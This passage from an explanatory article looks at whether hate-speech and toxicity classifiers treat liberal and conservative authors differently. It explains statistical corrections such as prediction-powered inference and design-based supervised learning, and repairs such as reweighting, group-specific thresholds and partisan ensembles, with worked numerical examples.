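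The finding about hatred is fragile, even though the classifier was better at this category than at the other four. A gap of less than half a percentage point in false positive rates would be enough to create it. The finding about stereotypes is also doubtful. At the classifier's F-score for stereotypes, about two thirds of the flags would be wrong, and a false positive rate twice as high for the conservative would be enough to create the finding.

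The difference in negative prejudice is much harder to explain by classifier error. The false positive rate would have to be more than five times as high for the conservative as for the liberal. A gap of two points, like the one in Fulay and Roy's data, would account for less than two of the roughly ten points. If recall also differed, at 40% for the liberal and 59% for the conservative, false positive rates of 4% and 13% would be enough. A gap that large probably didn't occur, though nothing in the main text rules it out. The team published its coded tweets, so others may be able to check the classifier separately for each side on the 1,400 it kept for testing.

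No correction of this kind can fix a slant in the human labels. The eight coders who answered questions about their politics averaged 2.46 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Badaan and colleagues found that the more liberal coders saw somewhat more negative prejudice and stereotyping. That doesn't show that they judged conservatives' tweets more harshly than liberals', but if they did, the corrected results would have the same slant.

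Another large comparison found the opposite pattern. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 13 million Twitter users' retweets of posts by members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared posts that a standard classifier rated as more toxic. This doesn't contradict the first comparison, which covered posts that users wrote rather than politicians' posts that they retweeted. But a classifier that rated one party's posts as more toxic than equally toxic posts from the other party could have affected this result too.

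### Combining hand labels with machine labels

A researcher who hand-labels a random sample of posts from each side doesn't need to estimate recall and false positive rates at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure how far the classifier's total is off in the sample and subtract that from its total for all posts:

estimated rate = classifier's rate on all posts − (classifier's rate in the sample − hand-labelled rate in the sample)

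In the invented example, suppose people label 500 of the right's posts and find 100 hostile ones, while the classifier flags 120. The classifier's rate is four points too high, so the corrected estimate for the right is 24% minus 4 points, or 20%.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the classifier's errors / n + variance of its labels / N)

where n is the number of hand-labelled posts and N the number with machine labels only. N is usually huge, so the first term decides the width, and a more accurate classifier gives a narrower interval. With large samples, the interval is valid however bad the classifier is, provided that the hand-labelled posts come from the same population as the rest.

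A bad classifier can still make the interval wider than hand labels alone would. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a newer version that multiplies the classifier's contribution by a weight, λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the classifier out. With a well-chosen λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from hand labels alone.

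Here is how the methods compare in the invented example, with 500 hand labels per side and a very large number of machine labels:

| Method | Estimated difference, right minus left | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 4 points | Close to 0 |
| Correction formula, error rates from the sample | 0 points | ± 5.1 points |
| Hand labels alone | 0 points | ± 5.0 points |
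| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0 points | ± 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ for each side | 0 points | ± 3.5 points |

The estimates are averages over many possible samples. The correction formula is no better than using the hand labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate error rates and discards their information about the true rate. With the best λ, 500 hand labels per side are about as informative as 1,000 without a classifier. That is a useful saving, but the result is still far less certain than millions of machine labels might suggest.

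Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, which can compare the two sides while adjusting for year, topic or type of user. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give partisanship and hate speech as an example of its use. The method has four steps:

1. Choose posts for hand-labelling at random, recording each post's chance of selection.
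2. Train a model on the hand-labelled posts to predict the human label from the machine label and other information. Use separate parts of the data for training and prediction.
3. Give each post a corrected value. For posts without a hand label, this is the prediction. For the others, it is the prediction + (hand label − prediction) / chance of selection.
4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

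Suppose each post has a 5% chance of selection, and the model predicts a 0.3 probability that one post is hostile. If the annotators select it and label it hostile, its corrected value is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.05, or 14.3. If they label it harmless, the value is −5.7. These values aren't meaningful for a single post, but each selected post represents 20, so the average over all posts is an unbiased estimate of the hostile share.

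As samples grow, the regression results approach what complete hand-labelling would have given, and the confidence intervals are valid even if the machine labels are badly biased towards one side. This guarantee requires every post to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for hand-labelling.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets with 100 hand labels each. On a misinformation dataset, a language model was 78% accurate. Estimates from its uncorrected labels were off by nine points on average, and fewer than 1% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate. With the correction, 96% of the intervals did. On a toxicity dataset where the model was only 57% accurate, the corrected estimates were hardly more precise than those from hand labels alone.

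### What the methods need from each side

Both methods need hand labels from each side. A single correction calculated from a mixed, hand-labelled sample would subtract two points from each side's rate, giving 18% for the left and 22% for the right and leaving the false difference unchanged.

The sample also has to be reasonably balanced. If 900 of 1,000 hand labels came from the left and 100 from the right, the margin of error for the difference would be 7.0 points, compared with 3.9 for an equal split. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) therefore advises researchers to stratify the hand-labelled sample by any groups they plan to compare.

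Labelling only the posts that seem difficult is a mistake if the results are meant to represent all posts. In Crayton's study, the scorer's precision for one prompt was 67% in a sample rich in difficult cases and 96% in a balanced one. Researchers can choose difficult posts more often, as long as every post has some chance of selection and they weight the results to correct for the uneven selection.

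Mehrotra and colleagues developed a method that assigns more of the hand-labelling to groups for which the model does badly. Their groups were annotators of different ages, not authors or parties. When GPT-5.2 rated how polite emails were, the method collected an average of 12 labels from people aged 50 and over, compared with 9 under random sampling. The error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average error over all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1. For offensiveness, the older group's error fell by less than half a point, while the average error rose from 3.9 to 6.0. An auditor who used this method for political groups might reduce the error for the side with less accurate results but increase it by more for the other side.

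Corrected results also miss more real differences. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran 2,361 tests of differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK took more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared the conclusions from language models' labels with those from human labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. Corrections like those of Egami and colleagues brought false findings down to the expected level, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 hand labels alone kept false findings to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for mixing hand and machine labels without a correction.

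The models in that study, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, are now old, and better ones should cause fewer errors. But the models are only part of the reason for the trade-off. In the invented example, a true difference of four points would be statistically significant only about half the time with prediction-powered inference and λ = 1. A researcher who must reliably detect a difference of that size needs more hand labels.

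### Repairing the classifier

Developers who decide the gap should be closed can also try to reduce the gap itself. To check whether a repair worked, they need a test set with authors from both sides. Repairs differ in what other information they require about people's politics.

| Repair | Whose politics the developer must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More labels from the worse-served side | Authors of the new training posts | Annotators' time |
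| Reweighting | Authors of all the training posts | Less stable training, and often more errors on the other side |
| Training for the worst group | Authors of all the training posts | Often lower overall accuracy |
| Separate thresholds | Every author, whenever the classifier runs | Different treatment of identical posts |
| Partisan ensemble | None, but it needs text from partisan sources | Running several models |

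Labelling more posts from the side where the classifier does worse is the safest repair, because it usually doesn't reduce accuracy for the other side unless the developer labels fewer of the other side's posts to compensate. It mainly helps if the gap comes from a shortage of examples. To check this, a developer can train the classifier on half of the labelled posts from the side with the worse results, then three quarters, then all of them. If errors on that side are still falling at the end, more labels should help. Labelling can be expensive if hostile posts are rare.

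Fine-tuning on human labels can also correct biases from a language model's earlier training. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that models without task-specific training exaggerated the link between a news article's tone on a topic and its perceived ideology. Fine-tuning brought the link closer to the one in human ratings. The study grouped articles by content, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning narrows the accuracy gap between groups of authors.

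Reweighting makes existing examples count for more but adds no new information. If a training set has 8,000 posts from the left and 2,000 from the right, giving each post from the right a weight of four makes the two sides count equally. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 10,000 posts are then equivalent to only about 6,400 equally weighted ones. Any mislabelled post from the right also does four times as much damage.

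Training for the worst group goes further by repeatedly giving more weight to whichever side has the larger errors, so that it minimizes the worse of the two results instead of the average. Suppose one model has 92% accuracy on the left and 80% on the right, and another has 88% and 84%. If 80% of posts came from the left, ordinary training would favour the first model, because its overall accuracy is 89.6% instead of 87.2%. Training for the worst group would favour the second, which has a gap of 4 points instead of 12 but makes 240 more mistakes per 10,000 posts. If the right's posts were harder to classify for reasons that no training could change, the algorithm would keep giving them extra weight and might make the left's results worse without improving the right's.

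With separate thresholds, the trained model stays the same, but posts from one side need a higher probability to be flagged. In the example at the start of this section, a higher threshold for the right could cut the right's false positive rate from 10% to 5%, the same as the left's. If the scores of hostile and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, recall for the right would fall from 80% to 68%. For every 1,000 posts by right-leaning authors, the classifier would wrongly flag 40 fewer harmless posts and miss 23 more hostile ones.

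A researcher would still need to correct the classifier's results after changing the threshold. The classifier would flag 17.7% of the right's posts and still flag 20% of the left's, so the false difference would go from four percentage points higher for the right to about two points higher for the left.

This repair also requires the most intrusive data. The platform would have to infer the politics of everyone who posts, and if it got 15% of them wrong, those users would face the other side's threshold. Two users who posted the same words could get different results because of their politics, which Peters objects to.

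### The partisan ensemble

Feng and colleagues suggest a repair that avoids sorting users. They combined classifiers built on their left-leaning and right-leaning language models, hoping that the models' different strengths would complement each other. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Task | Average partisan model | Best partisan model | Original model, no partisan text | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
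| Hate speech, first dataset | 88.6% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Hate speech, second dataset | 89.8% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| Misinformation | 87.2% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 90.9% |

The ensemble beat each individual model on all three datasets, by about two points on misinformation. But the main text reports only overall scores for the ensemble, whereas it breaks down the individual models' scores by target and outlet. Feng and colleagues showed that the ensemble raised the average, but did not show that it narrowed a gap between targets or outlets, and they did not test authors.

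A higher average doesn't imply a smaller gap. For example, suppose three models are each 80% accurate on both sides' posts and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent on the left's posts but identical on the right's, the vote will be right 89.6% of the time on the left's posts and 80% of the time on the right's. Average accuracy rises from 80% to about 85%, but the gap grows from zero to almost ten points.

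The improvement may not come from the political mix. Combining several models often raises accuracy, whatever text they were trained on, because some of their mistakes cancel out. Comparing the partisan ensemble with an ensemble of the same size trained on non-partisan text would show whether the partisan text made a difference. Reporting both ensembles' results by political group would also show whether either one narrowed the gap.

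Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble takes more computing power and may need people to settle disagreements between the models. They also suggest pretraining a model on text chosen for its task. For example, a classifier for white supremacist hate speech could be pretrained on posts from communities critical of white supremacists. They expect suitable text to be hard to collect. A classifier built this way might also do worse on hate speech from other sources, so it would suit a narrow task better than moderating a whole platform.
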